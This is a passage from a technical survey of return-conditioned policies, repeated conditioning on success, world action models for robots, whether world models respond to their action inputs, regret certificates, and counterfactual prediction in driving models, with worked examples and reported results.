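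Return conditioning also has trouble combining the best parts of different episodes. Suppose one recorded traveller took a fast road to a junction and a slow road from there, and another took a slow road to the junction and a fast road from there. A method that values each step separately can join the two fast roads. A model conditioned on the total time has no example of a trip that was fast throughout. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning cannot combine episodes in this way in general, even with infinite data.

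These weaknesses were easy to miss because the usual tests, simulated robots and Atari games, are nearly deterministic.

### Asking for an average

Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably reach a goal z by this kind of conditioning exactly when the goal carries no information about the environment's random choices:

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

The goal "earn 1" fails this test because it changes the gamble's chance of winning from a half to certainty. Their method, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with an average over similar episodes:

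1. One network sorts the episodes into clusters. Its training favours clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network predict how the environment responds.
2. A third network learns the average return in each cluster.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the state and that average.

In the gambling example, each cluster can contain the episodes with one action. The lucky gambles then get the label −2.5, like the unlucky ones, and only the safe action gets the label 1.

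In their experiments with the gambling game, Decision Transformer earned −0.02 on average and ESPER earned 1, the highest possible average. In a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where the player wins by making a 128 tile, Decision Transformer won 57% of its games at its best target, a strong method that estimates the value of actions won 70%, and ESPER won 81%. Training Decision Transformer on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve its play.

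ESPER needs a reasonably good model of how the environment responds in order to separate luck from skill. Predicting actions was meant to replace predicting consequences, but ESPER has to do both. Its adversarial training can also be sensitive to settings.

### A cautious first card

Conditioning on success can also lead to bad decisions because the recorded agents would have made bad choices later. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* calls this *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrates it with a card game. In each of three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player chooses afterwards. Any other sequence loses.

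The best first card is a diamond. But suppose the model has learned from players who choose at random. After a diamond, such a player has a one-in-four chance of choosing two more, whereas a heart wins half the time. The model, asked for a winning player's first card, therefore predicts a diamond with probability

(½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓

The model underestimates how well it will play after the first card. If it started with a diamond, it would again condition on winning before the second and third cards, and would choose a diamond with certainty each time. But its prediction for the first card is based on players who choose their later cards at random.

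The remedy is to let the conditioned model play, train a new model on its games, and condition that model on winning too. In the second round of conditioning, the players in the data always follow a first diamond with two more. A diamond now wins every time and a heart half the time, so the probability of a diamond is

(⅓ × 1) / (⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × ½) = ½

Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond.

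| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| None (random play) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The first round makes the opening card worse but still raises the chance of winning, because it corrects the later cards.

The general theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a single reward at the end that is either won or lost. If the first policy gives every action some probability in every state, then repeated conditioning on a win converges to an optimal policy. For a game with one move, the policy after k rounds is

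πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ

so the best action eventually outweighs all others, however rare it was at first. The proof for longer games works backwards. The last move improves first, which brings the chance of winning after each earlier move closer to its best value, and the same argument then applies to those moves. Planning with a self-model improved in the same order in the corridor of rooms.

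Repeated conditioning also reduces the effect of luck. In the gambling game, if "win" means earning exactly 1, the odds of the safe action against the gamble rise from 2 to 1 in the first round to 4 to 1 and then 8 to 1. But the procedure maximises the chance of the named result, which may not maximise the average reward. If "win" means earning 1 in the choice between a certain 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of 1, every round of retraining selects the one-in-ten chance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as favouring actions whose returns have a high upper tail over actions with a high average return.

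### Retraining in practice

The researchers who devised the card game tested retraining on tic-tac-toe, using a small Decision Transformer that had learned from all 255,168 possible games. They asked it for wins against an opponent that moved at random, then retrained it twice on its own games. A win counted as 1 and a draw as ½. The model's average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first retraining and 0.83 after the second. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after both, although it had moved first in all the retraining games.

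These results support the prediction that retraining improves play, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed reason. The measured gap between the model's choices with and without conditioning on victory should eventually close, but for first moves it fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. The theorem guarantees that the gap closes only in the limit, so two rounds may have been too few.

A second experiment tested self-delusion. The model learned from experts how to open a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the code, part of which changed from game to game. The model had learned that the lock opens soon after somebody flips the last switches, and it predicted the same result from its own guesses. Training on its own attempts reduced the error in this prediction, measured as a divergence, from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still didn't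 have the code.

Practical systems usually don't retrain the way the theorem describes. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of methods that includes Online Decision Transformer, which keeps learning as it acts. The agent receives a command, such as a target return, and acts on it. Training then relabels the episode with what the agent achieved and treats its actions as a good way to achieve that.

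With relabelling, the model again learns from lucky outcomes. In the gambling game, an agent that receives the command "lose 6" will take the first gamble, because only that action can lose 6. Half the time it earns 1 by chance instead. The relabelled episode then trains the model to gamble when someone asks for 1. The theorem about repeated conditioning avoids this problem because it applies only to agents that are trying to win and are scored on that goal alone.

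Štrupl and colleagues prove that relabelling methods converge to optimal behaviour in deterministic worlds. In worlds close enough to deterministic, their behaviour is near-optimal, at least under certain conditions or when the method mixes some random actions into the policy. In other worlds, a tiny change in the world's probabilities can change performance abruptly. The analysis assumes finite worlds and unlimited data, so collecting more episodes would not remove the problem.

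### Robots that generate video and actions

World action models, which combine video prediction with action generation, apply the same idea to robots, using an instruction instead of a target score. Engineers usually train them on demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through a task. Most demonstrations succeed, so a model given the instruction "put the bowl on the tray" predicts what a successful operator would do.

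Many of these models generate data by *flow matching*. Training mixes a clean example x (a video clip or a sequence of movements) with random noise ε,

x_τ = (1 − τ) x + τ ε

and teaches a network v to predict the direction from the clean example to the noise, ε − x. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise at τ = 1 and takes small steps the other way, x ← x − Δτ · v(x, τ), until τ reaches 0.

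World action models use this procedure in two main designs. With o for the current observation, o′ for the future video, a for the actions and ℓ for the instruction, they sample as follows:

- Video first: draw o′ from p(o′ | o, ℓ), then draw a from p(a | o, o′).
- Both together: draw o′ and a from p(o′, a | o, ℓ).

In the video-first design, the model generates a complete video of the task, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the movements that would produce it. The video model can learn from footage without action labels but, as Zhang and colleagues point out, errors in the generated video can carry over to the movements. In the joint design, each step removes a little noise from both the video and the actions, and the model can use the partly denoised version of one to refine the other. This tends to make the video and actions consistent, but the joint part of the training needs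 recordings with action labels.

Neither design compares the consequences of different actions. If some successful demonstrations show a tossed ball bouncing into the bin, a video-first model may generate video of the bounce and then infer the toss. How often this happens on real robots is unclear. Tabletop tasks are fairly predictable, and a robot that looks again after every few movements can recover from some bad luck.

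The same network can also serve as a planner's world model. Unified World Models, a 2025 system, gives video and actions separate noise levels. A quantity held at zero noise acts as a given, and one left as pure noise carries no information. The choice of what to hold fixed determines what the network computes:

| Use | Future video | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pure noise | Generated |
| Forward model | Generated | Held at chosen values |
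| Inverse model | Held at a given video | Generated |
| Video predictor | Generated | Pure noise |

A planner needs the forward model. Cosmos Policy, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes, generates candidate actions, predicts the future observations and value for each, and uses these predictions to evaluate the candidates. Simple sampling doesn't make this comparison, but confounding in the training data can still bias the comparison.

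### Whether joint training helps

The order of generation seems to matter little on familiar tasks. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of one model on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The version that generated video first succeeded in 98.6% of attempts, the version that generated video and actions together in 97.6%, and the version that chose actions first in 96.8%. A version in which the future video and the actions could not influence each other succeeded in 98.0%. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test could not show much difference between the designs.

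Preparing the video network made a much larger difference. On LIBERO's long tasks, the video-first model succeeded 68.4% of the time when it started from a general video generator. The success rate rose to 97.8% when Yu and colleagues first adapted the generator to predict forward in time and trained it on robot and human video without action labels.

Clearer differences appear on unfamiliar tasks. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a model, both trained to predict video. One also generated the future video while choosing actions, and the other skipped this step to save time.

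| Test | Success with future video | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks seen only in video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Zhou and colleagues then stopped the video generation early. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a single pass of the video network, with the future frames still pure noise, provided nearly all of the benefit. The nine passes that turn the noise into a finished video added at most 1.8 percentage points on any test. The robot therefore benefits from something the network computes about the task on its first pass, and hardly at all from generating a finished picture of the outcome before it acts.

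*Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (Su, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) makes the consequences of specified actions an explicit training target. When a model generates video and actions together, its video part receives only noisy versions of the actions, or none at all, so it never has to predict what follows from a specified action. In 60% of the training examples for the paper's model, OneWM, all the actions are noisy and the model has to generate them. In 15%, it receives the exact actions and predicts only the video. In the remaining 25%, it receives the first few actions and generates the rest.

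OneWM succeeded more often than two otherwise similar models that never saw exact actions. On LIBERO it scored 95.0% against 92.6% for the better of the two. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting and other conditions, it scored 59.3% against 53.4%, though it did worse than both when only the lighting changed. On a harder set of household tasks it scored 36.7% against 28.3% for the one competitor tested there. Learning to choose actions also made the predicted video match the real outcome more closely than in a model that learned only to predict video.

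Earlier studies found different results for this second effect. Su and colleagues report that joint training improved WorldVLA, a 2025 model, at both tasks, while it helped NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 choose better actions but slightly reduced its video quality. The balance of examples may partly explain the difference. When Su and colleagues cut the share of fully noisy examples to 30%, OneWM's video predictions stayed about as good, but its success rate on LIBERO-Plus fell from 59% to 38%.

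OneWM improves the policy without comparing the predicted results of different actions. When it controls a robot, it generates actions from the current view, as an ordinary policy would. The policy apparently improves because learning about consequences gives the network a better representation of the scene.

The model may also need to distinguish the action it commands from the one the robot carries out. When a humanoid robot leans forward to reach for something, a separate controller adjusts the movement to keep the robot balanced, so its hand may not end up where the policy sent it. In *HWAM*, Yang, Rong and colleagues (2026) train a model to generate each command together with the resulting body position. The same network also learns to predict video from commands and positions, and commands and positions from video. It succeeded in 70.6% of attempts to pick up candy, compared with 43.3%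 for Fast-WAM, a world action model that doesn't predict body positions and doesn't predict future video while running.

World action models do not always beat simpler policies. *Physical AI* describes a towel-folding test on a real robot in which π0.5, a policy that maps images and instructions to actions, outperformed both variants of a world action model.

### Feedback from the robot's own movements

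A robot can detect one kind of error in video-first models without trying the task. The imagined arm may bend where it has no joint or jump between frames, and the movements inferred from the video are then jerky or too fast for the motors. *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, EVA, that corrects this with reinforcement learning. EVA generates a video, infers the movements with a fixed inverse model, and penalises the video generator when they are jerky or exceed the robot's speed or acceleration limits.

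People who rated 210 generated videos found the arm's motion plausible in 91.4%, up from 70.5% before this training. Ratings for contact with objects rose only from 83.3% to 86.2%, and ratings for following the instruction fell from 90.5% to 89.5%. The success rate on 21 simulated tasks rose from 45.8% to 52.3%. The feedback mainly improved what the penalty measured. It came from the model's own inferred actions, which no robot carried out during this training, so it contained no information about whether the object would move as predicted.

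Finding out what actions do requires carrying them out, including actions that a good operator would avoid. Yu and colleagues did this in a simulator by resetting it to situations from the demonstrations, trying other sequences of movements, and recording the results whether or not the task succeeded. They then gave a forward model one of 16 action sequences from the same starting point and checked which of the 16 actual outcomes its prediction most resembled. A model trained only on demonstrations matched the right outcome 21.1% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a model trained on the alternative actions and about 6% for guessing.

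Training on alternatives also improved the inverse model. Yu and colleagues adapted the video generator to four new tasks but left the inverse model unchanged. An inverse model given only the current situation and the imagined video succeeded 21.5% of the time after training on demonstrations alone, and 84.0% after training on a mixture of demonstrations and alternatives. When trained on demonstrations alone, a version that also received the instruction and the earlier history did well on two of the new tasks but never succeeded on the other two. It may have learned to recognise a task and reproduce the operator's usual movements, which would fail when the video showed different ones.

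Retraining only on successful attempts, as in the card game, would have discarded many of these recordings. Failed grasps are poor examples of what to do, but they are as useful as successful ones for learning what a movement causes.

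## Whether a model uses the action it is given

Even when a planner can enter its choice of action as an input to the model, the predictions may hardly depend on it. The forward model of Yu and colleagues received every movement as an input, but after training on demonstrations alone it picked out the right result in only about one case in five.

### What ignoring the action costs

Suppose that 95% of recorded drivers brake at an amber light and 5% accelerate. Braking always stops the car at the line, and accelerating always takes it through. A model that uses the pedal position can predict the outcome with certainty. A model that ignores it does best by predicting a stop with probability 0.95 every time. If the loss is −log₂ of the probability given to what actually happened, this second model loses on average

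0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

per step. Training can therefore gain at most 0.29 bits by learning what the pedals do, while a video model has thousands of other details to predict in every frame. But when a planner asks what would happen if the car accelerated, the model gives the true result a probability of only 5%.

In general, a model that ignores the action can do no better than p(s′ | s), the average over the behaviour policy. Its extra loss is then

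I(A; S′ | S) = E[log₂ p(s′ | s, a) − log₂ p(s′ | s)]

This quantity, the *conditional mutual information*, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next state when the present state is already known. It cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action given the present state. So if the present state nearly determines the recorded action, ignoring the action loses almost no information about the next state, however large the action's physical effect. If 99% of the drivers braked, the loss would be at most 0.08 bits, and if all of them did, it would be zero.

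The model's error is much larger when a planner queries it than on the recordings. If the planner tries both pedals equally often at the amber light, the model's average loss is 2.2 bits. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that whenever different actions lead to different outcomes, every predictor that leaves out the action has an error above some positive minimum, which no training can remove. For this planner, the minimum is 1 bit.

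*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. On a given set of states and actions, knowing the action cannot improve any model's predictions by more than the mutual information. This limit is low for expert demonstrations, and a larger network cannot raise it. It applies only to those states and actions, and a model may still generalise correctly to others. At the amber light, a network that fitted the recordings perfectly would have to use the pedal, because ignoring it would make predictions worse by 0.29 bits, which is small but not zero. Tests are needed to show whether trained networks do so.

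### Swapping the action

The simplest test gives a trained model the wrong action and checks whether its forecast changes. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Does the Action Matter?*, did this with models that forecast driving scenes as maps of labelled regions (road, car, pole and so on). The action was the car's speed and rate of turning. Their score, mIoU, measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. These are the results for forecasts about half a second ahead on two driving data sets:

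| Action given to the model | Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|
| None (separate model without an action input) | 57.0 | 45.0 |
| The true action | 59.5 | 45.6 |
| An action from a different drive | 36.3 | 38.6 |

Giving the model the true action improves accuracy by at most 2.5 points, because most of what a car will do in the next half second can be predicted from its recent motion. But a wrong action lowers accuracy by up to 23.2 points, so this small gain was enough for the model to learn to depend strongly on its action input.

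A second design had almost the same accuracy on Cityscapes, 59.1, but lost only 14.8 points when given a wrong action. It received the action once, along with the input images, whereas the first design used the action to rescale the features in every layer. In a synthetic world where the next action usually differed from the previous ones, the two designs depended on the action about equally. Architecture therefore mattered most when the model could infer the action from the past, and accuracy on recordings did not show how much each design depended on the action it was given.

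This test cannot show that a model responds correctly to an action. The recordings contain only the future that followed the true action, so even a perfect model would score worse when given a different action. Checking the response requires knowing what would have happened after that action.

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 1,750 action sequences across 50 robot tasks in a simulator and compared the gripper's path in the simulator with its path in the generated video. The sequences were expert demonstrations, slightly altered expert actions, expert actions moved to a different starting scene, actions chosen by a learned policy, or samples from the whole range of feasible movements.

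All six models trained on expert demonstrations did worse on the other actions. The error in the gripper's path rose by 1.0 to 3.5 centimetres, and the share of videos with visible defects, such as a broken or vanishing arm, rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the failed videos looked plausible but showed a movement that nobody had commanded.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

A model may fail on an unusual action because the training data contained nothing like it. Nam and colleagues designed AnyGoal to rule out this explanation. They made eight variants of four standard tasks, in which every position, angle and command lies within the range of the training data, but many combinations are rare or absent. The models learned only from expert recordings of the original tasks.

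The tests covered LeWM and SMWM, which learn their own image features together with the dynamics; DINO-WM, which uses a fixed image encoder trained on other data; and DriftWorld and IRASim, which generate future images. Nam and colleagues also trained predictors that received the true positions and angles instead of images. The table gives the percentage of successful plans on the original task and then on the variant. It leaves out IRASim, which solved only 5% of the original Push-T tasks.

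| Variant | New goal | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom Route | Follow a bent path | 89 → 81 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 73 | 100 → 100 |
| Avoid-T | Reach a corner without touching the block | 85 → 27 | 85 → 85 | 74 → 11 | 43 → 0 | 93 → 100 |
| Stack-T | Lay the block upside down over the target | 85 → 46 | 85 → 32 | 74 → 41 | 43 → 19 | 93 → 71 |
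| Anti-goal | Push the block away from the target | 85 → 57 | 85 → 51 | 74 → 42 | 43 → 14 | 93 → 81 |
| Avoid-Peg | Move around a box without touching the peg | 27 → 28 | 70 → 74 | 35 → 37 | 63 → 69 | 74 → 92 |
| Extract-Peg | Pull the peg out instead of inserting it | 27 → 6 | 70 → 24 | 35 → 11 | 63 → 19 | 74 → 17 |
| Cube-Hop | Move the gripper without the cube | 31 → 7 | 73 → 75 | 60 → 89 | 31 → 49 | 30 → 95 |
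| Cube-Diagonal | Grip the cube by its edges | 31 → 27 | 73 → 52 | 60 → 55 | 31 → 35 | 30 → 19 |

Avoid-T needs only simple movement across a flat surface, but three of the four image-based models in the table failed most of the time. The predictors that learned from the same expert behaviour but received the true state succeeded in 99% to 100% of attempts. The failures therefore depended on learning from images as well as on the experts' narrow habits.

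Even with the true state supplied, success fell on all four variants that require the agent to move an object, and most when it had to pull out the peg, so vision does not fully explain the drop either. A likely reason is that movement through free space depends only on the hand's position and the command it receives. A model that has learned this rule can apply it anywhere, even if no expert ever moved away from the block. When the hand touches an object, the result also depends on the angle, the point of contact and the grip, so a new combination may follow a rule that does not appear in the recordings.

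Prediction error was a poor indicator of these failures. DriftWorld's error over one prediction step on Avoid-T was 0.71 times its error on Push-T, yet its success rate was zero, compared with 43% on Push-T. With the true state supplied, the error on Stack-T was up to 476 times as high as on Push-T, but success was only moderately lower, at 71% compared with 93%. The error on Push-T was so close to zero that even a large multiple of it was small. The planner carried out 25 steps between observations, so it had few chances to correct a bad plan.

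SMWM was the exception on Avoid-T. It has nearly the same design as LeWM, but it is trained with an inverse dynamics model, so its features have to keep enough of the action's effect for the action to be inferred from them. This requirement helped in free space but not on Stack-T or Extract-Peg.

Nam and colleagues found that LeWM responded weakly to actions in the other three original tasks, as it had in Push-T. They kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine others, and measured how much LeWM's internal features changed. The features changed least where the experts' behaviour was most predictable, as expected from the mutual information. This is a correlation, however, and Nam and colleagues caution that a weak response is not necessarily wrong.

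### Training on actions nobody took

Radha and Goktas (2026), in *UWM-JEPA*, measured the action's contribution inside the model itself. Their model predicts learned features of future observations, and the matrix that drives the predictions has the form

H(a) = H₀ + a H₁

where H₀ is the base dynamics and H₁ describes how the action alters them. If H₁ were zero, every action would lead to the same prediction. After ordinary training, in which the model had to match the features of the recorded future, H₁ was only about 0.03 times the size of H₀.

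Radha and Goktas explain that the recorded future already contains the action's effect, so the model can match that future without using the action input. A predictor that sees only the past could do this only if the action can be inferred from the past, or if the learned features leave out most of the action's effect. An encoder trained together with the predictor can learn to leave out this effect, because that makes the features easier to predict.

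They changed the training target as follows:

1. Start from the simulator's state at the current moment and draw a new random sequence of actions.
2. Run the simulator with these actions to produce a future that is not in the recording.
3. Give the predictor the new actions, and train it to match the features of the new future.

The same starting point now leads to different targets for different actions, so a predictor that ignores the action is penalised. The ratio of H₁'s size to H₀'s rose to 1.00, with a standard deviation of 0.15 over three training runs.

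The model could then predict whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later, which depended on the actions. It was right 77% of the time with the correct actions and 64% with wrong ones, while always giving the more common answer would score 53%. A conventional recurrent network with the same number of parameters, trained on the same targets, always gave the more common answer, whatever the actions were. A recurrent network trained directly to make this prediction reached 96%, so it could use the actions. The new targets were not enough to make every design use them when predicting features.

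The experiment was small, with a 16 × 16 matrix as the model's whole internal state, five possible actions, and simple systems resembling a spring or a pole balanced on a cart. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from an exact state, so a collection of videos is not enough.

Chen and colleagues use a similar idea at a larger scale, with a 5-billion-parameter video generator. Their model, WorldSync, learns from pairs of simulated episodes that start from the same scene but contain different actions, A and B. One part of its training loss compares the predicted difference between the two futures with the true difference. Whatever the futures have in common cancels out, so this part of the loss measures only the effect of changing the action. The training data also includes the four kinds of non-expert action from their tests. WorldSync followed actions more accurately than all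 six other models, even when those were trained on the wider range of actions.

### Giving the action's effects more weight

Without a simulator, designers can still change how much each part of a recording counts. Most of a robot video shows a table and a wall, and the usual training loss averages over all of it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAER*, let the model find the parts that depend on the action. During training they hide the action in 10% of the examples, so that the model also learns to predict without one. In the remaining examples they compare its two predictions at each location i in the video:

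Sᵢ = ‖vᵢ(with the action) − vᵢ(with the null action)‖

The *null action* here means that the action is missing from the input, not that the robot stands still. Training then multiplies the loss at each location by Sᵢ divided by the average of S over the clip. If one location in twenty responds to the action and the others do not respond at all, each responsive location has a weight of 20 in the 90% of examples that include the action. Every location has a weight of 1 in the remaining 10%. Averaged over all examples, a responsive location therefore has a weight of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 = 18.1, and a background location has a weight of 0.1.

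Fang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on two sets of robot tasks, on camera movement and on videos that follow a given pose. The overall score rose in all four. On the robot tasks, it rose from 57.7 to 61.8 out of 100 in one set and from 62.4 to 63.1 in the other. Some measures of image quality and of how well the video followed the intended path became slightly worse. Ordinary training was often ahead early on, before the model had learned enough about actions to locate their effects.

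The null prediction corresponds roughly to p(s′ | s) and the action-conditioned prediction to p(s′ | s, a), so S compares the same two quantities as the mutual information. As a result, when the action can be predicted from the state, the two predictions agree and S is small, even if the action has a large physical effect. CAER also keeps the total weight of each clip the same, so a clip of a driver accelerating at an amber light counts no more than before. Fang and colleagues note that S does not measure an interventional effect, because the comparison starts from a noisy version of the real future, which already reflects the action.

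### Support and regret

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) judges a model by the decisions it leads to. Its measure, *regret*, is the expected result of the best available action minus that of the action the planner chose, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

The bound on regret has two terms. The first multiplies the model's typical error in valuing actions, measured on the recordings, by a factor that grows as support shrinks. The second is the predicted value that the planner gives up by staying close to the recorded behaviour. The first term is the relevant one for a model that ignores actions, because an average over the recordings mostly reflects common actions and is a poor measure of error on rare ones.

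At the amber light, comparing a planner that always brakes with one that always accelerates gives a multiplier of

√(1/0.95 + 1/0.05) ≈ 4.6

If only one driver in 200 accelerated, the multiplier would be about 14, so the same measured error would allow three times as much regret. If no driver accelerated, the multiplier would be infinite and the bound would not limit regret at all.

Nobody knows the best action in advance, so Kim and colleagues turn the bound into a *certificate* that compares the planner with each available action. For each one, the certificate subtracts the model error times the multiplier from the planner's predicted advantage over that action. If the result stays above a small negative tolerance for every action with enough support, the decision can be trusted. The calculation needs only the training data and some held-out recordings, and it assumes that no hidden confounder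 influenced the recorded choices.

In the simulated version of Language-Table, a task in which a robot pushes blocks around a table, 22% of decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, against 0.38 for the rest. Video quality did not identify good decisions. The 22% of decisions whose predicted videos had the highest PSNR, a measure of image quality, had a regret of 0.49, worse than the 0.26 of the others.

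Some of this separation came from comparing models trained on different amounts of support, since the certificate passed 37% of decisions where support was high and only 4% where it was low. Among the decisions of a single model, the certificate's correlation with regret was weaker (−0.40, compared with −0.67 overall), but still much stronger than PSNR's, which was about −0.03.

### Matching the remedy to the gap

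The certificate is the first part of CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), a procedure for deciding what to do when a model's predictions are not good enough for planning. *Upweighting* makes rare actions count for more in training. *Rollout* generates more predicted futures for each action and averages them, and *exploration* carries out actions that the data covers poorly and adds the results.

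Kim and colleagues built data sets in which a default action accounted for most of the recordings and other actions for 25%, 5% or 0.5%. These are the average regrets over four sets of tasks:

| Method | 0.5% other actions | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Upweighting only | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| More rollouts only | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| New data only | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
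| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| World action model | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |

CURE collected new data only at the lowest level of support, which is why the "new data only" row matches the ordinary model elsewhere.

The world action model did much worse than an ordinary world model used for planning. However, the tests disadvantaged any method that learns from what people usually do, because the test scenes often required actions other than the default. A policy that copied the recorded behaviour did about as badly as choosing at random. The result is therefore weak evidence about robots trained on demonstrations that mostly succeed.

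Upweighting increases the loss a model incurs by ignoring the action. If the recordings of accelerating drivers count ten times as much and those of braking drivers about half as much, the two pedals have equal weight, and ignoring them adds 1 bit of loss per step instead of 0.29. This requires knowing which action each recording contains and how often people take it in each situation. It also requires enough examples of the rare action. An action taken 5% of the time would appear in 500 of 10,000 recordings, but one taken 0.5% of the time would appear in only 50, each of which would need a weight of about 100. In simulated Language-Table, upweighting cut regret from 0.25 to 0.17 when the rate was 5% and made no difference when it was 0.5%. Upweighting can also do harm by making training noisier, as it did on a task with a robot arm pushing a block, so CURE checks held-out recordings before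 using it.

More computation cannot replace missing data. Averaging over more rollouts removes random variation in the predictions, but a model that ignores the action will make the same mistake in every rollout.

An accurate simulator can fill the gap completely, even for actions that nobody ever took. Without one, somebody has to carry out the actions. In simulated Language-Table at the lowest level of support, adding 300 recordings chosen to cover missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number from the original behaviour policy reduced it to 0.38, as did recordings chosen where the model was most uncertain. Spreading the new recordings evenly over all actions worked nearly as well as targeting the missing ones, because almost every action was short of data.

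Bateman and colleagues found a larger difference in Push-T. Their method, AIM, sends an agent to collect data and rewards it for each step by

log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s)

plus a bonus for visiting situations that the data covers poorly. Here β is the probability that the existing data gives to the action in that state, and q is the probability that an inverse dynamics model gives it after seeing the result. The reward is high for an action that the experts rarely took but that leaves a recognisable effect.

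One test measured how much of the gripper's true position a world model's predictions covered during a weak policy's attempts. A model trained on 3,000 expert episodes scored 0.27. Training on 300,000 expert episodes raised the score only to 0.28, while adding 500 episodes collected by AIM to the original 3,000 raised it to 0.49. Adding 500 episodes from two standard exploration methods instead lowered the score slightly.

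AIM's advantage was mostly in predicting the gripper. Both the AIM model and the one trained on 300,000 episodes scored 0.40 on the block's position. When the policy pushed the block away from its target, the larger expert data set gave better predictions of where the block went (0.28 against 0.20). All of these tests were in simulation, and AIM has to retrain several networks as the data grows.

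New data can also be free of hidden confounding if the rule for choosing actions during collection uses only information available to the model. Upweighting existing data does not remove this confounding.

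## Whether a world model can say what would have happened

A world model that responds correctly to its action input can predict what happens if a car accelerates, but it can still be wrong about what would have happened if the car had accelerated during a drive that was already recorded. Suppose a car with a camera approaches a junction at a steady speed, and a red car pulls out of a side street. An investigator wants to know what the camera would have filmed if the first car had accelerated just before the red car appeared. The red car would still have pulled out, because its driver would have had no time to react. But if the investigator gives the model only the earlier frames and the new action, nothing in the input indicates that the red car is coming, so the model may show an empty side street.

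The investigator's question is a counterfactual, the third of Pearl's three kinds of causal question. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) contrasts what usually happens after an action with what would have happened in one particular episode. Researchers often use "counterfactual" more loosely. For example, *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it to predictions of what several candidate actions would lead to from the current situation, made without an observed outcome as input. In Pearl's terms, these are predictions about interventions.

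### Inferring what was hidden

The standard method for answering a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer the hidden state of the world, including any chance events, from everything observed, including the outcome.
2. *Action*: replace the recorded action with the alternative.
3. *Prediction*: work out what follows from the inferred hidden state and the new action.

Let H be the history before the action, F what the camera recorded afterwards, w the hidden state and a′ the alternative action. The probability of a future y is then

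- if the driver accelerates: Σ_w P(y | w, a′) P(w | H)
- had the driver accelerated: Σ_w P(y | w, a′) P(w | H, F)

Both formulas average the same predictions over the possible hidden states. They differ only in whether the weights depend on the recorded outcome F. If a car pulls out in one of every five approaches that look like this one, a car appears in 20% of the videos generated with the first formula and in all of those generated with the second. A better model or more data would only bring the first figure closer to 20%.

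Abduction is easy when the model generated the original episode. Video generators turn random numbers into frames, so a program can store those numbers and reuse them with a different action. *Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) builds pairs of videos this way. Both videos use the same random numbers, so any difference in a part of the scene that the action could not have affected must be the model's error. A dashboard recording has no such numbers to reuse, so its hidden state has to be inferred.

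### Replaying one drive under two actions

Several developers have said their models can make counterfactual predictions. The developers of the driving model Vista claimed a "counterfactual reasoning ability", and the developers of Drive-WM, another driving model, said it could generate counterfactual events. Waymo has shown simulations of a recorded drive along a different route, and Google DeepMind has made a related claim for Genie 3. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, object that the usual procedure gives the model only the earlier frames and a new trajectory. This leaves out abduction, the step of inferring unobserved conditions from what actually happened.

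A real drive happens only once, so it cannot show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to run each scene three times. In the first run, the car followed its original path and an event occurred: a vehicle came out of a side street, cut in ahead or braked. The second run repeated the scene with the car accelerating, slowing or stopping, which gave the true counterfactual. The third run kept the car's action from the second but left out the event.

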